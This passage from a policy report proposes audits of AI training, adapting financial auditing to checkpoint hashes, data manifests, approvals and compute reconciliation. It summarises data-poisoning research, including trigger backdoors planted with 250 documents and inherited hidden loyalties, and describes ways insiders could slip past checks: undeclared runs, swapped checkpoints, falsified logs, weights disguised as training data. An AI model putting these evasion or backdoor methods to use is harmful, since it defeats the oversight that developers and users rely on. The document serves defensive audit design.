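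These sums matter to a small biotechnology company but would be minor for a frontier AI developer. An audit of training would probably cost more than an audit of financial controls, at least at first, because the auditors would need scarce specialists and would have to invent many of their tests. Audits could also slow innovation, which might cost a company more than the audit itself. At the same House hearing, Allen (2025) presented research suggesting that 404(b) may lead young companies of any size to invest less in innovation and produce less of it. AI companies would probably object similarly to approvals that slow down their researchers.

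### How reliable the auditors are

The reliability of an attestation also depends on whether the auditor did the work. The PCAOB inspects a selection of audits each year and reports how often the auditor lacked enough evidence to support its opinion. In 2025 its staff examined parts of 780 audits by 143 firms. The results below come from *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026).

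| Audit firms | Deficient audits, 2024 | Deficient audits, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four US firms | 20% | 8% |
| Six US firms in global networks, including the Big Four | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms with more than 100 listed clients | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms with 100 or fewer listed clients | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US firms in global networks | 24% | 26% |
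| Other non-US firms | 76% | 58% |

The PCAOB chooses most audits for inspection because they look risky, as Ho and Flook (2026) explain in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results for 2025*, so these rates do not describe the average audit. An audit is deficient if the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence for it. The accounts may still be correct, as the PCAOB (2026) notes in its inspection report on Deloitte. Even after the improvement, inspectors found such deficiencies in almost a quarter of the audits they examined.

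The improvement is disputed. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 37 per cent in 2023 to 28 per cent in 2024 and 5 per cent in 2025, which the firm credits to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, is sceptical. In *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), he calculates that the Big Four's combined rate would have been 14 to 17 per cent, rather than 8, if earlier trends had continued. He puts the odds that chance explains the fall from 2024 at 1 in 14,000.

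Kramer suspects that the PCAOB has become more lenient. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, has replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget. Kramer admits that this explanation is speculative, because the law keeps the inspection process secret. But enforcement has weakened. The PCAOB took 37 disciplinary actions against auditors in 2025, down from 51 in 2024, and its fines fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026).

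Audits of brokerage firms did much worse. Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors found faults in 66 per cent of the audits they selected in 2025, down from more than 75 per cent the year before.

In *Delve*, published in March 2026, the anonymous group DeepDelver (2026) accused the compliance start-up Delve of faking evidence and writing auditors' conclusions that audit firms simply approved. The group said its members were former customers and that it had worked from a leaked spreadsheet. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, it alleged that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports it examined were nearly identical, including their grammatical errors, with only the company's name and logo changed.

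Delve denied the claims. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the company said that it does not issue the reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the opinions, and that the supposedly pre-filled evidence was standard templates. Some repeated wording is normal, because companies use similar cloud services and are assessed against the same criteria. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are more suspicious. According to Bright Defense's *SOC 2 Audit Quality Faces New Pressure As Vendor Risk Grows*, reviewers of accounting firms' work may treat them as a sign that an engagement broke professional standards.

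Concern about the quality of SOC 2 reports extends beyond Delve. Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's working group on SOC 2, said in the Journal of Accountancy article *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* that speed may reduce quality and objectivity. Companies pay for these reports largely to win customers, and many would rather have a quick report than a thorough one. An AI company that wanted an attestation for marketing would have the same incentive.

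### From accounts to training runs

Much of the method could transfer to AI training. An auditor could trace one dataset from collection to the finished checkpoint and test whether each control was well designed and operated throughout. Just as financial auditors look for late and unusual ledger entries, training auditors should look closely at a short, unscheduled round of fine-tuning just before release, especially if a senior person ordered it.

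The biggest difference between auditing accounts and auditing AI training is that accounts have to agree with outside records. An auditor can ask a bank for the company's cash balance, ask customers what they owe, and count the goods in a warehouse. If an executive invents a sale, no customer pays for it, and someone has to keep explaining the missing cash. Training has few such outside records, and even a cloud provider's bill shows only that the chips were in use, not which data they processed. A hidden behaviour in a model also creates no shortfall for anyone to explain, so it could go undetected for years.

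This makes controls more important in training and their failures harder to repair. In the billing example, the monthly comparison with cash could make up for four missing approvals. If four datasets entered a training run without approval, the auditor would have no equally good second check, because poisoned data can look harmless.

Auditors of training would also have to tolerate fewer exceptions. A company generally can't overstate a balance by more than the amount it recorded, so a financial auditor can roughly estimate the maximum damage. The harm from an unapproved dataset has no similar limit, so an exception that would be trivial in a SOC 2 report could be enough to carry out an attack. Testing a sample of approvals is therefore a weak basis for an opinion on training, and a system that blocks every unapproved run would give the auditor much stronger evidence.

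Financial auditors also have settled criteria, with COSO for controls and a large body of accounting rules for the figures. Nobody has agreed what an AI training process must include or how large a departure from it would be material. The AICPA, an accountants' professional body, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company are piloting an assurance certification for AI systems and agents, which the Journal of Accountancy expects to launch fully in early 2027. A certificate for an AI product would not necessarily cover how the developer trained the model behind it.

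If an AI company listed its shares, Sarbanes-Oxley would not require an audit of how it trains its models, because the Act's requirements on controls concern financial reporting. The auditor would test controls over subscription revenue and spending on chips, but not over the choice of training data. AS 2201 defines these controls to include preventing or detecting unauthorised use of the company's assets, such as a computing cluster, but only where that use could have a material effect on the financial statements. An insider's secret fine-tuning run might cost a few thousand dollars in computing time, far too little to have such an effect.

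## What a declared training process must specify

An auditor can attest only to a claim that could turn out to be false. Without agreed criteria for AI training, a company would have to write most of the criteria itself and make them precise enough to pass the tests of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

### Testing a vague promise

Accountants test criteria for relevance, objectivity, measurability and completeness. If a company published the sentence "We review our training data," it would fail all four tests.

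The ICAEW, a professional body for accountants in England and Wales, says that relevant criteria help the users of an auditor's report make decisions. A government buyer worried about secret loyalties, for instance, wants to know whether anyone looked for planted examples in the training data. The company could truthfully say that it reviews its data even if it checked only for duplicates and copyright problems.

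Criteria are biased, and therefore not objective, if they let the company count whatever it already does as a review or let the person who assembled a dataset also review it.

Under the PCAOB text, a criterion is measurable if competent people who apply it would ordinarily get similar results. If an automated filter scanned every file but nobody read any, one auditor could conclude that the company had reviewed all its data, and another that it had reviewed none.

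Criteria are complete when they leave out nothing that would change the auditor's conclusion. For example, a review of the training data in March does not cover files added in April or the checkpoint from which training starts.

A company could declare this rule: "Before a dataset enters a training run, two people who did not assemble it must record their approval of its exact files, after one of them has read 1,000 examples chosen at random." An auditor could then look for a dataset that broke the rule. The company would still need other rules for scorers and checkpoints.

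If the criteria are vague, the PCAOB text rules out a cheaper review as well as a full examination. It does allow several suitable sets of criteria for the same subject. For example, one business might measure customer satisfaction by how many complaints it resolves and another by repeat purchases. Two AI developers could likewise get clean opinions against very different declarations, so a buyer would have to read the criteria before comparing the two.

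Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set criteria instead of accepting the company's choice. A shared standard would be better. Under the PCAOB text, criteria are ordinarily suitable if a group of experts developed them through a proper process that included public comment. Accountants are not close to having such a standard for training. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* (2026), the AICPA is revising its general attestation standards for engagements that begin from June 2029. However, both of the new subject-specific sections it proposes are about sustainability reporting.

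### What the declaration has to contain

A company could sensibly split its declaration in two. One document would set standing rules, such as who approves data. Before each training run, staff would file a short declaration naming the exact files and settings.

Every stage, from pretraining to the last round of fine-tuning, needs an entry with the hash of its parent checkpoint. If the company merges several sets of weights, it should list the hash of each. An auditor can then trace the released model back to the start of pretraining and notice any gap. Nobody can predict the hash of a stage's output, so staff have to record it when the stage ends.

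Banerjee and Aarne point out that the weights change so often within a training stage that there is no stable hash to check. They consider saving the weights, data, settings and random seeds at every step, but expect storage to become a major bottleneck. A trillion weights at two bytes each take 2 terabytes, so saving them after each of 100,000 steps would take 200 petabytes. The declaration should therefore state how often the training program saves a checkpoint.

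The company needs a data manifest that lists every file with its hash, its source, and any filtering or editing. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording the web address and date of text from the internet, and which model generated each synthetic example. They also want data suppliers to find ways to prove that nobody tampered with the data they sell, such as a record of everyone who handled it. The manifest should identify each filter by its hash. The company has good reason to keep the filters' code secret from most people, because an attacker who knows how a filter works can write text that gets past it.

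The declaration also needs the version of the training code and every setting, such as the learning rate and the order of the data. It should end with a rule that anything not on the list counts as a deviation. SLSA, an industry specification for securing software production, provides a precedent. Its strictest build level requires a complete list of the settings that an outsider can control, and SLSA advises anyone checking a build to reject settings they did not expect.

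For reinforcement learning, the company should identify every scorer. A scorer may be a reward model, which has learned to score answers, or a grader, which marks them against instructions or a known solution. The declaration should include a training record for each reward model and a hash of each grader's instructions. It should also name the exact version of the document that states how the model is meant to behave, so that a reviewer who finds 5,000 examples praising the chief executive can check them against it.

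The company must also say who may start, change or stop a run, and whose approval each action needs. SLSA's rules for reviewing code are a useful model. At the top level, two trusted people must approve the final version of each change. Approval for one use doesn't carry over to another, so a dataset that reviewers approved for a small experiment would need fresh approval for a model the company plans to release. Overrides also need strict limits. If the standing rules let the chief executive waive any requirement, almost any run would comply with them.

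Logs need rules on which events they record, who can alter them, and how long the company keeps them. A sensible minimum would be to keep them until nobody uses any model descended from the run. The law may sometimes require the company to delete personal data. SLSA allows deletions from a code repository's history only for legal or privacy reasons, and recommends that two people authorise each deletion and that the organisation log it. A company could apply the same rules to training data and keep each deleted file's hash.

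Emergencies also need a procedure, because an engineer who sees a run failing overnight can't wait for two people to sign off. The rules could let one person pause a run but not add data or change settings. If someone has to do more than pause the run, the company could keep the resulting checkpoint out of use until two people have reviewed what happened.

Finally, the company must state which period and models the declaration covers, including models it uses only internally. Otherwise, management could leave out an inconvenient model, much as it can draw a narrow boundary in a SOC 2 system description.

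### What existing formats record

Software developers already have a format that resembles a declared process. Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues (2019) describe *in-toto*, a system in which a project's owner signs a "layout". The layout lists the steps for producing a piece of software, their order, who may carry out each one, and which files may go in and come out. Whoever carries out a step signs a record of the files they used and produced. The customer's software then compares these records with the layout.

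This would suit a chain of checkpoints well. Each step must use the exact file that the previous step produced, so a replaced checkpoint would fail the comparison. Torres-Arias and colleagues estimate that their three deployments could have addressed between 83 and 100 per cent of historical attacks on software supply chains. A layout can also require several parties to carry out the same step and get the same result, but this strength would not transfer easily to training because repeated runs do not normally match exactly.

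The layout is also only as good as the rules its owner writes. The in-toto specification imposes no rules of its own, and gives the example of a layout with no code review. Torres-Arias and colleagues also assume that no attacker has the owner's signing key. A chief executive who controlled that key could sign a new layout that allowed the tampering.

SLSA focuses on recording how a company built a piece of software, including the build system, settings and input files. These records are easy to forge at SLSA's lowest level, but forging them at the highest would require a flaw in the build system that most attackers could not exploit. Even at that level, the list of input files only has to be as complete as is practical, which is a serious gap for training because the data matters most. SLSA also discourages keeping every intermediate file, which in training would include most checkpoints.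 It can reduce the risk from insiders at an honest company, but it does not protect against a malicious maker of closed-source software.

Other formats describe the finished model. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation in which the developer lists a model's files with their hashes and signs the list, so that users can check that they have the model the developer published. The signature would also be valid on a poisoned model. The foundation's working group planned to add details such as training data sources and hardware, and Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* also describes trusted records of the training workflow as a future step.

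A software bill of materials lists a program's components, and two of the main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, have versions for machine learning. In SPDX, the developer describes training in a single free-text field, *informationAboutTraining*, which is optional according to ND-CRANE's guide *SPDX 3.0 AI Package*. A developer could fill it with "We fine-tuned the model on carefully chosen data", which no auditor could test. Settings such as the learning rate have a more structured field, *hyperparameter*. CycloneDX has optional sections for a model's datasets and for the workflow that produced the model. These sections could hold more of a declared training process, but the developer decides how much to enter.

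*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a NIST draft, proposes voluntary templates for describing datasets and models to the public. NIST plans to submit the work for development as an international standard, a process that would include the expert review accountants look for in criteria. But the templates don't cover controls on who may change a dataset or model. EU law requires some documentation of training.

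In frontier AI frameworks, developers explain how they manage catastrophic risks, generally by stating which dangerous capabilities they will test for and what safeguards they will add if they find them. A developer could follow its framework exactly without declaring which data went into any training run.

| Format | Exact files | Steps and permissions | Main gap for training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
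| SLSA | Outputs; inputs as far as practical | Review of code changes | Incomplete inputs; dishonest companies |
| in-toto | Inputs and outputs of each step | Yes | The company can choose weak rules |
| OpenSSF Model Signing | Published files | No | How the company trained the model |
| SPDX | Possible | Free text | No testable account of training |
| CycloneDX | Possible | Optional description of the workflow | The developer chooses the level of detail |
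| Frontier AI frameworks | No | Rarely for a single run | Written to manage risk, not to record training |

### One fine-tuning run, declared in full

Suppose a company wants its model, Cedar, to answer tax questions better. It plans one round of supervised fine-tuning on 2 million examples and files the declaration below on 13 March. Each hash is shortened here to its first four characters; a common type has 64.

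| Item | Declaration for run 31 |
| --- | --- |
| Parent checkpoint | Cedar-Base, hash 4c1e |
| Data | 2,000,000 examples, manifest hash 9b27: 1,400,000 from a named contractor and 600,000 that Cedar-Chat (hash 71d5) wrote |
| Code and settings | Code version a83d; fixed learning rate and random seed; one pass through the data in batches of 500, or 4,000 steps |
| Scorer | None, because the model only imitates examples |
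| Intended behaviour | Behaviour document, version 12 |
| Permissions | Engineer A may start the run; any engineer on call may pause it; nobody may change it |
| Approvals | Data reviewer B and research lead C must both approve this declaration before the run starts |
| Checkpoints | One every 500 steps, with its hash logged immediately; the last is the output |
| Logs | Approvals, starts, stops, restarts and hashes of all files read; the security team keeps them until no descendant of the model is in use |
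| Interruptions | Restart only from the last checkpoint that this run saved, and log the reason within an hour |
| Period and coverage | From 13 March until the company releases the output; no other training in between |

After the run, management could make this assertion: "Run 31 followed its declaration of 13 March. It used only the declared parent checkpoint, data, code and settings. B and C approved the declaration before the run started. The output, hash e6f0, is the model we released on 2 April, and we did not train it further." The assertion needs its last sentence because the company could otherwise follow the declaration and then release a different model.

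An auditor with reliable logs could catch an insider who replaces 250 examples after B and C have approved the data, because the hash of the altered file would no longer match the manifest, even though the dataset still contains 2 million examples. Reading a random sample of 1,000 examples would be a much weaker check. The sample would have only about a 12 per cent chance of including even one of the 250, and the reader would then have to recognise it as poisoned. The hash comparison works only if the training program calculates the hash from the data it actually loads.

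The auditor could also detect a replaced checkpoint. Suppose the run crashes at step 2,700 and someone restarts it from a file labelled "step 2,500". The data, approvals and number of steps all look correct, but the file's hash differs from the one the program logged at step 2,500. Someone may have picked the wrong file by mistake or substituted poisoned weights.

A third deviation is probably innocent. Engineer A raises the learning rate after B has approved the declaration but before C has. Both approvals are genuine, but they cover different settings, so the run does not have the two approvals it needs.

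These comparisons would not detect poisoned examples that were already in the dataset when B and C approved it, because every hash would match. They would also fail if someone who controlled the logs had falsified them. Proofs of what a training run computed may eventually reduce this problem.

### Keeping a declaration accurate as research changes

Researchers change their training pipelines daily. If the declaration fixes every detail of several months of work, staff will breach it within days. The auditor then has to sort through hundreds of harmless exceptions and could easily miss a saboteur's change among them. If the declaration lets staff "adjust data and settings as needed", nobody can breach it, so a clean audit opinion proves nothing.

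One remedy is to declare rules for changes and log every change. For example, a company could let one engineer adjust the learning rate within a stated range, but require two approvals for any new data, filter, scorer or code. Changing the parent checkpoint or the intended behaviour would require a new declaration.

The ranges have to be narrow where small changes can do great harm. An engineer who could replace 1 per cent of the data in run 31 without approval could insert 20,000 new examples, far more than the 250 documents used to plant a backdoor in Anthropic's pretraining experiment. A declaration can therefore reasonably give a range for the learning rate, but it has to specify the contents of a dataset exactly.

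Changes to the rules need at least as much approval as changes to a run, and should never apply to earlier work. Otherwise, an executive could loosen a rule on the morning of a run and tighten it again in the afternoon. The company could give its auditor a hash of the declaration before training starts, so that nobody can rewrite it later without being detected.

SLSA has a rule for lapses that would transfer well to training. If an organisation switches off a control over its code and later restores it, it can claim continuous use of that control only from the next version onward. The consequences would be harsher in training, because restoring a control doesn't remove what the weights absorbed while it was off. If the two-approval check is off for an afternoon, every checkpoint from that afternoon is in doubt, and so is every later model that the company builds on them. The company would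 have to retrain from the last checkpoint before the lapse or disclose the exception.

Experiments need looser rules, since most never contribute to a released model. SLSA lets an organisation leave experimental code unprotected and requires review when someone moves that code into a protected version. An AI company could likewise log all experiments automatically and require approval only when a dataset or checkpoint enters the main line of development. Logging has to start when an experiment does, because nobody knows in advance which experiments will succeed.

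These rules would still slow developers down, though Amironesei and Dunietz note that documentation can speed up a release by making information easier for staff to find. Brundage and colleagues would use automated monitoring to catch changes in fast-moving parts of a system, and would have auditors return after major events such as a new release. Auditors then wouldn't have to examine every small change, and company staff could focus on changes to data and scorers.

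The most practical approach is to declare rules for changing the training process, but the attestation then covers only whether authorised people made every change in the declared way. Approvers who get 50 requests a day will probably read few of them carefully, so the declaration should also limit how many requests one person may handle or specify what each approval must involve.

### Naming the AI models that write code and data

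A declaration should cover AI models as well as human staff, because AI agents now lead part of the research at companies such as Anthropic. For each AI model that writes training code or data, the company should record the hash of its weights, because the model behind a product name can change. It should also record the model's instructions, what it has permission to change, and the person responsible for it.

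SLSA distinguishes a "trusted person", a human who may approve changes, from a "trusted robot", a program that may act only in defined situations and that nobody can alter alone. An AI agent would qualify as a trusted robot only if no single person could change its weights or instructions. An organisation may permanently exempt a trusted robot from two-person review. This exemption is reasonable for a simple program that updates software libraries but would be dangerous for an agent that writes training data.

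An AI model shouldn't count as one of the two required approvers either, at least while nobody can rule out that it has a secret loyalty. Using two copies of the same model would be even worse, since both would share any hidden loyalty. AI reviewers could still be very useful because they can read all 2 million examples, which a person cannot. The company could keep both human approvals and declare AI review as an extra step, preferably using another developer's model.

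Synthetic data needs particular care because of subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a trait through data that seems unrelated to that trait. Banerjee and Aarne explain that this happens only if the model that generates the data and the model trained on it share a base model. In run 31, Cedar-Chat generated 600,000 of the examples used to train Cedar-Base. If Cedar-Chat is an earlier fine-tuned version of Cedar-Base, a hidden loyalty in it could pass to the new model even if B and C read every example. The declaration should therefore state the ancestry of any model that generates training data, and the auditor should also request that model's training records.

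Those records may lead to an older model that wrote data for Cedar-Chat, and so on back to models the company trained before it kept proper logs. SLSA avoids a similar problem by rating each piece of software separately from the components it depends on. An AI company could set a cut-off date and make no claims about earlier models, but a loyalty that someone planted before that date could still pass to new models without breaching the declaration.

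## Checking the records of data, code and access

Once a company has declared its training process, an auditor can compare the declaration with records of what happened. Many of these records come from tools that software companies already use, so an outsider could inspect them without new technology. But the company controls nearly all of these records, and an insider who can tamper with training may also be able to tamper with them.

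### What an outsider could inspect

| Record | Tampering it could reveal | Who could falsify or suppress it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dataset manifests and samples | Files that someone added, removed or changed after approval; poisoned text, if a reader recognises it | Whoever compiles the manifest or controls the program that hashes the files |
| Code history | Changes to a filter, scorer or training script | Administrators of the code repository |
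| Job-scheduler and compute logs | Undeclared runs, restarts and extra training steps | Administrators of the computing cluster |
| Access logs | People opening or changing data, weights or logs without a work reason | Security administrators; anyone using a colleague's account |
| Approval tickets | Missing or late approvals, and people approving their own work | Administrators of the ticket system; approvers who collude |
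| Checkpoint lineage | Replaced weights, or an undeclared stage or merge | Whoever controls both the stored weights and the log of hashes |
| Interviews | Informal exceptions, pressure from executives, false records | Staff who lie, or whose managers have coached them |
| Whistleblower reports | Orders to tamper with training or hide evidence | Dishonest informants; managers who block reports |

The auditor should hash the stored data files independently instead of accepting the hashes in the manifest. Because the declaration identifies each filter, the auditor could also rerun the filter on a raw file and compare the result with the file used in training. Filtering software, unlike training, can usually reproduce its output exactly.

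Auditors can also check some data against a copy outside the company. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how countries could check each other's compliance with AI agreements, and many of its methods would also work for auditing a company. It suggests tracing a random sample of the data to its place in a public dataset, or asking the third party that supplied the data to confirm it, much as a financial auditor asks a bank to confirm a balance. This would reveal text that an insider added later, but not text poisoned before the company obtained it.

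The code history shows who changed a program and when, but an insider could run a version that never entered the repository. The auditor therefore has to match each version to the job scheduler's log, which shows what ran on the chips.

Baker and colleagues describe a more elaborate trick, in which a developer hides finished weights inside the "training data" and writes code that copies them into the model. They suggest checking that the code has the normal structure of training. It should measure the error on a batch of data, calculate how each weight affected that error, and adjust the weights to reduce it. Code that copies in finished weights would need further disguise to fit this pattern.

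Records are more useful when auditors compare them. For example, an approval ticket may show that a reviewer signed off on a dataset. If the access log shows that the reviewer never opened it, the approval is very weak evidence of a review. Falsifying both records is also harder if different people administer them.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend write-once storage, which prevents anyone from changing a log entry later. It can't prevent someone from making a false entry or switching off logging before they act. For checkpoints, the company could send each hash to the auditor as soon as the training program saves the file. Someone who later replaced the weights could change the company's log to match, but not the auditor's copy of the hash.

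An executive could order several administrators to alter their records at the same time, but all of them would have to keep the secret, and the auditor could interview any of them.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

Large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of employees, and Baker and colleagues describe which of them would probably know about each kind of violation. If a company misstates how it trained a model, the researchers and engineers who worked on that model might notice. If it hides an entire training run, the staff who manage the computing cluster might also know.

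An interviewer could show employees the part of the declaration that covers their own work and ask whether it is correct. An engineer who suspects nothing may mention that the team used a different filter that month. This makes interviews useful even when nobody intends to report wrongdoing.

Potential whistleblowers need a way to speak without their managers finding out. Baker and colleagues suggest sending relevant staff on routine visits to an office that the inspectors control. If every visit lasts equally long, managers can't tell who reported something. They also suggest financial rewards, paid only after independent confirmation because rewards can encourage false allegations.

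The authors consider it unclear how well these methods work even for large violations, because that depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. An engineer can slip 250 documents into a dataset alone, so there may be no accomplice to interview.

### Matching computing power to declared runs

Reconciliation means comparing two records of the same activity and explaining any difference. Auditors of training need it because checking only declared runs will never reveal an undeclared one. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on audit sampling, notes that sampling recorded items in accounts cannot reveal omitted ones. To look for unrecorded sales, an auditor can start from shipping documents and check that each shipment has a matching sale. An auditor of training should likewise start from chip use and look for a declaration that explains it.

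Suppose a company runs 10,000 chips continuously for 30 days, a total of 7.2 million chip-hours. It declares training runs that required 1.2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Each chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 3.6 × 10¹⁸ an hour. According to Baker and colleagues, training commonly achieves around 50 per cent of the theoretical maximum. The declared runs would then account for:

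1.2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (3.6 × 10¹⁸ × 0.5) ≈ 6.67 million chip-hours

About 530,000 chip-hours, or 7 per cent of the total, are left over. They could have gone to a secret training run, or the chips may have achieved 46 per cent of their maximum instead of 50. Underestimating efficiency is more dangerous, because a company that actually achieved 55 per cent would need only 6.06 million chip-hours for the declared work and could hide another 600,000. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that the auditor assume high efficiency, although this makes it harder for an honest but less efficient company to account for all its chips.

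*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) states that a data centre operator would have to show that too little unexplained computing remains to carry out a violation. This would be good evidence against the secret training of a whole new frontier model, but weak evidence against a small round of fine-tuning. At $2 per chip-hour, a secret $4,000 run would use 2,000 chip-hours, or 0.03 per cent of the month's total. Even if the auditor could explain 99 per cent of the chip-hours, the remaining 1 per cent would be enough for 36 such runs.

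The auditor needs to check individual jobs as well as totals. Every job in the scheduler's log should correspond to a declared run, a logged experiment or some other known task, such as serving customers. An administrator might start a job outside the scheduler, so the auditor should also compare the log with each chip's activity. If the log shows 64 chips idle on Saturday night but they were drawing full power, the lab has to explain why.

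Outside records of computing are easier to find than outside records of data. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), cloud providers can estimate how much computing a customer used from information they already hold for billing. Those estimates could also reveal a developer that splits one large run between several accounts or providers, if the providers share them. When a company uses its own data centres, no outside provider has these billing records.

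Electricity measurements may eventually fill that gap. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports a method that detected at least 96 per cent of training runs in simulated data-centre power data when the operator did not try to hide them. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes using a probe outside a single chip to flag undeclared training. Both methods look for training where the operator has declared other work, so they would help most with chips that a company says it uses only to serve customers.

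None of these methods would reveal an insider who replaces some of the data in a declared run, because the run would use the same number of chip-hours. Baker and colleagues explain that computing is easier to account for than data because AI chips are specialised and take up a lot of space. A dataset takes up very little space, and 250 documents would fit easily on a memory stick.

### How many approvals to test

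Auditors usually test a random sample of approvals. If 5 per cent of all approvals are missing, the chance that 59 picked at random are all in order is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.049. An auditor who tests 59 approvals and finds no exception can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the deviation rate, meaning the share of approvals that are missing, is below 5 per cent. PCAOB guidance treats a tolerable deviation rate of 5 per cent or less as reasonable when an auditor wants a high degree of assurance from the sample.

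One exception among the 59 approvals would raise the upper limit on the exception rate to about 8 per cent. The auditor would have to test 93 approvals to allow for one exception and still support a rate below 5 per cent. The auditor should ordinarily count a missing ticket as an exception, since otherwise an insider could improve the result by deleting it.

The sample size hardly depends on the number of approvals, so 59 would be enough for a company with 20,000 a year. But if just under 5 per cent of those approvals were missing, that would be nearly 1,000, and an attacker may need only one. To support a missing rate below 1 per cent, the auditor would have to test 299 approvals without finding an exception. For a rate below 0.1 per cent, the auditor would have to test 2,995.

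The auditor doesn't need a sample to answer simple questions. A short program could check whether each of the 20,000 tickets has signatures from two different people, both dated before the run it authorises. The auditor could then use the sample for questions that require judgement, such as whether the approvers understood what they were signing.

### How many documents to read

Reading a random sample of training data is much less effective, because an attacker may need only the 250 poisoned documents mentioned earlier. That number comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), who trained 72 models, the largest with 13 billion weights, for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Most of the larger models trained on far more clean data than the smaller ones. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The backdoor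 counted as working if the finished model wrote normally until the trigger appeared and then produced gibberish.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

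Producing gibberish is a very simple behaviour, and a secret loyalty might need many more examples. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. They did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) has since shown that some backdoors from pretraining survive later clean training, in models of 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights trained on data that was 0.1 per cent poisoned. If one document in a thousand were poisoned, a random sample of about 3,000 documents would have a 95 per cent chance of including a poisoned one, but an attack with only 250 documents would be far harder to find.

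Suppose a training set contains 10 billion documents, of which 250 are poisoned, and an auditor reads 1 million at random. The sample is 0.01 per cent of the whole, so each poisoned document has a 99.99 per cent chance of being outside it. The chance that the sample includes at least one is:

1 − 0.9999²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.025

An auditor who read a million documents would have a 2.5 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the 250. For a 95 per cent chance, the auditor would have to read about 119 million, or 1.2 per cent of the corpus.

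The auditor also has to recognise a poisoned document when it appears. An auditor who recognises only one in ten needs a sample ten times as large. The table below assumes one minute per document and 1,800 working hours a year.

| Share of poisoned documents that a reader recognises | Documents to read for a 95% chance of finding one | Share of the corpus | Years of work for one person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
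| All | 119 million | 1.2% | 1,100 |
| Half | 238 million | 2.4% | 2,200 |
| One in ten | 1.19 billion | 12% | 11,000 |
| One in a hundred | Impossible | — | — |

In the last row, even reading all 10 billion documents would give only a 92 per cent chance of finding a poisoned one. These figures are also optimistic, because they treat each poisoned document as an independent chance to notice something. An attacker would probably write all 250 in a similar way, so a reader who missed the first would likely miss the rest.

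Random sampling works much better for checking controls than for checking the content of training data. A missing signature is easy to recognise, and the auditor only needs to show that such lapses are uncommon. But to rule out an attack that uses 250 poisoned documents, the auditor would have to show that fewer than one document in 40 million is poisoned.

Reading is more practical for small datasets. The auditor still needs to read about 1.2 per cent of the documents, but that is only about 24,000 of the 2 million examples in the fine-tuning run described earlier. Ten people could read them in a week. This would be a worthwhile check on the data that insiders can most easily poison, provided the readers could recognise poisoned examples.

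### Automated screening and risk-based selection

Software can screen all 10 billion documents, so no document goes unchecked merely because it was outside the sample. But a filter can still fail to recognize a problem in a document it screens. PCAOB guidance warns of the same risk for auditors, who can examine every item and still fail to notice what is wrong with it.

Suppose a filter catches 99 per cent of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of clean ones. It would flag about 248 of the 250 poisoned documents, along with 10 million clean ones. One person would need more than 90 years to read them. The company could delete everything flagged, but Banerjee and Aarne warn that realistic filters also remove a lot of good data, which makes the model less capable. An attacker could also make up for the filter by planting more documents, as the earlier calculation showed.

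Baker and colleagues list other ways to screen data. An auditor could compare how often each token appears with what is normal for that kind of text, or have a capable AI model look for suspicious content. Adding 250 documents to 10 billion would barely change the token frequencies, but checking frequencies might reveal that a small dataset labelled as tax advice contains something else.

To judge how far to trust a clean screening result, the auditor needs to know how well the filter works. Banerjee and Aarne recommend canary testing, in which someone plants samples known to be malicious and checks that the filter catches them. As with approvals, if the filter catches all of 299 randomly chosen test samples, the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that it catches more than 99 per cent of poisoned samples of that kind. The auditor should choose the samples and keep them secret, because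 an insider who knew them could weaken the filter against everything else. The company must also remove the test samples before training.

A good result covers only the kinds of poison tested, and researchers have since produced poisoned data that filters miss. Screening is still useful audit evidence because it can show that the company applied its declared filter to the declared files and that crude attacks would probably have failed, but it can't support an opinion that the data contains no poison.

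The auditor can also choose what to read according to risk. Under the PCAOB standard, auditors should individually examine any items for which they cannot justify the risk of sampling. In training, these might include data that one person assembled alone, files that arrived after the first approval, and text written by a related model. Examples that mention the company's executives also deserve attention, because a secret loyalty could be designed to benefit them.

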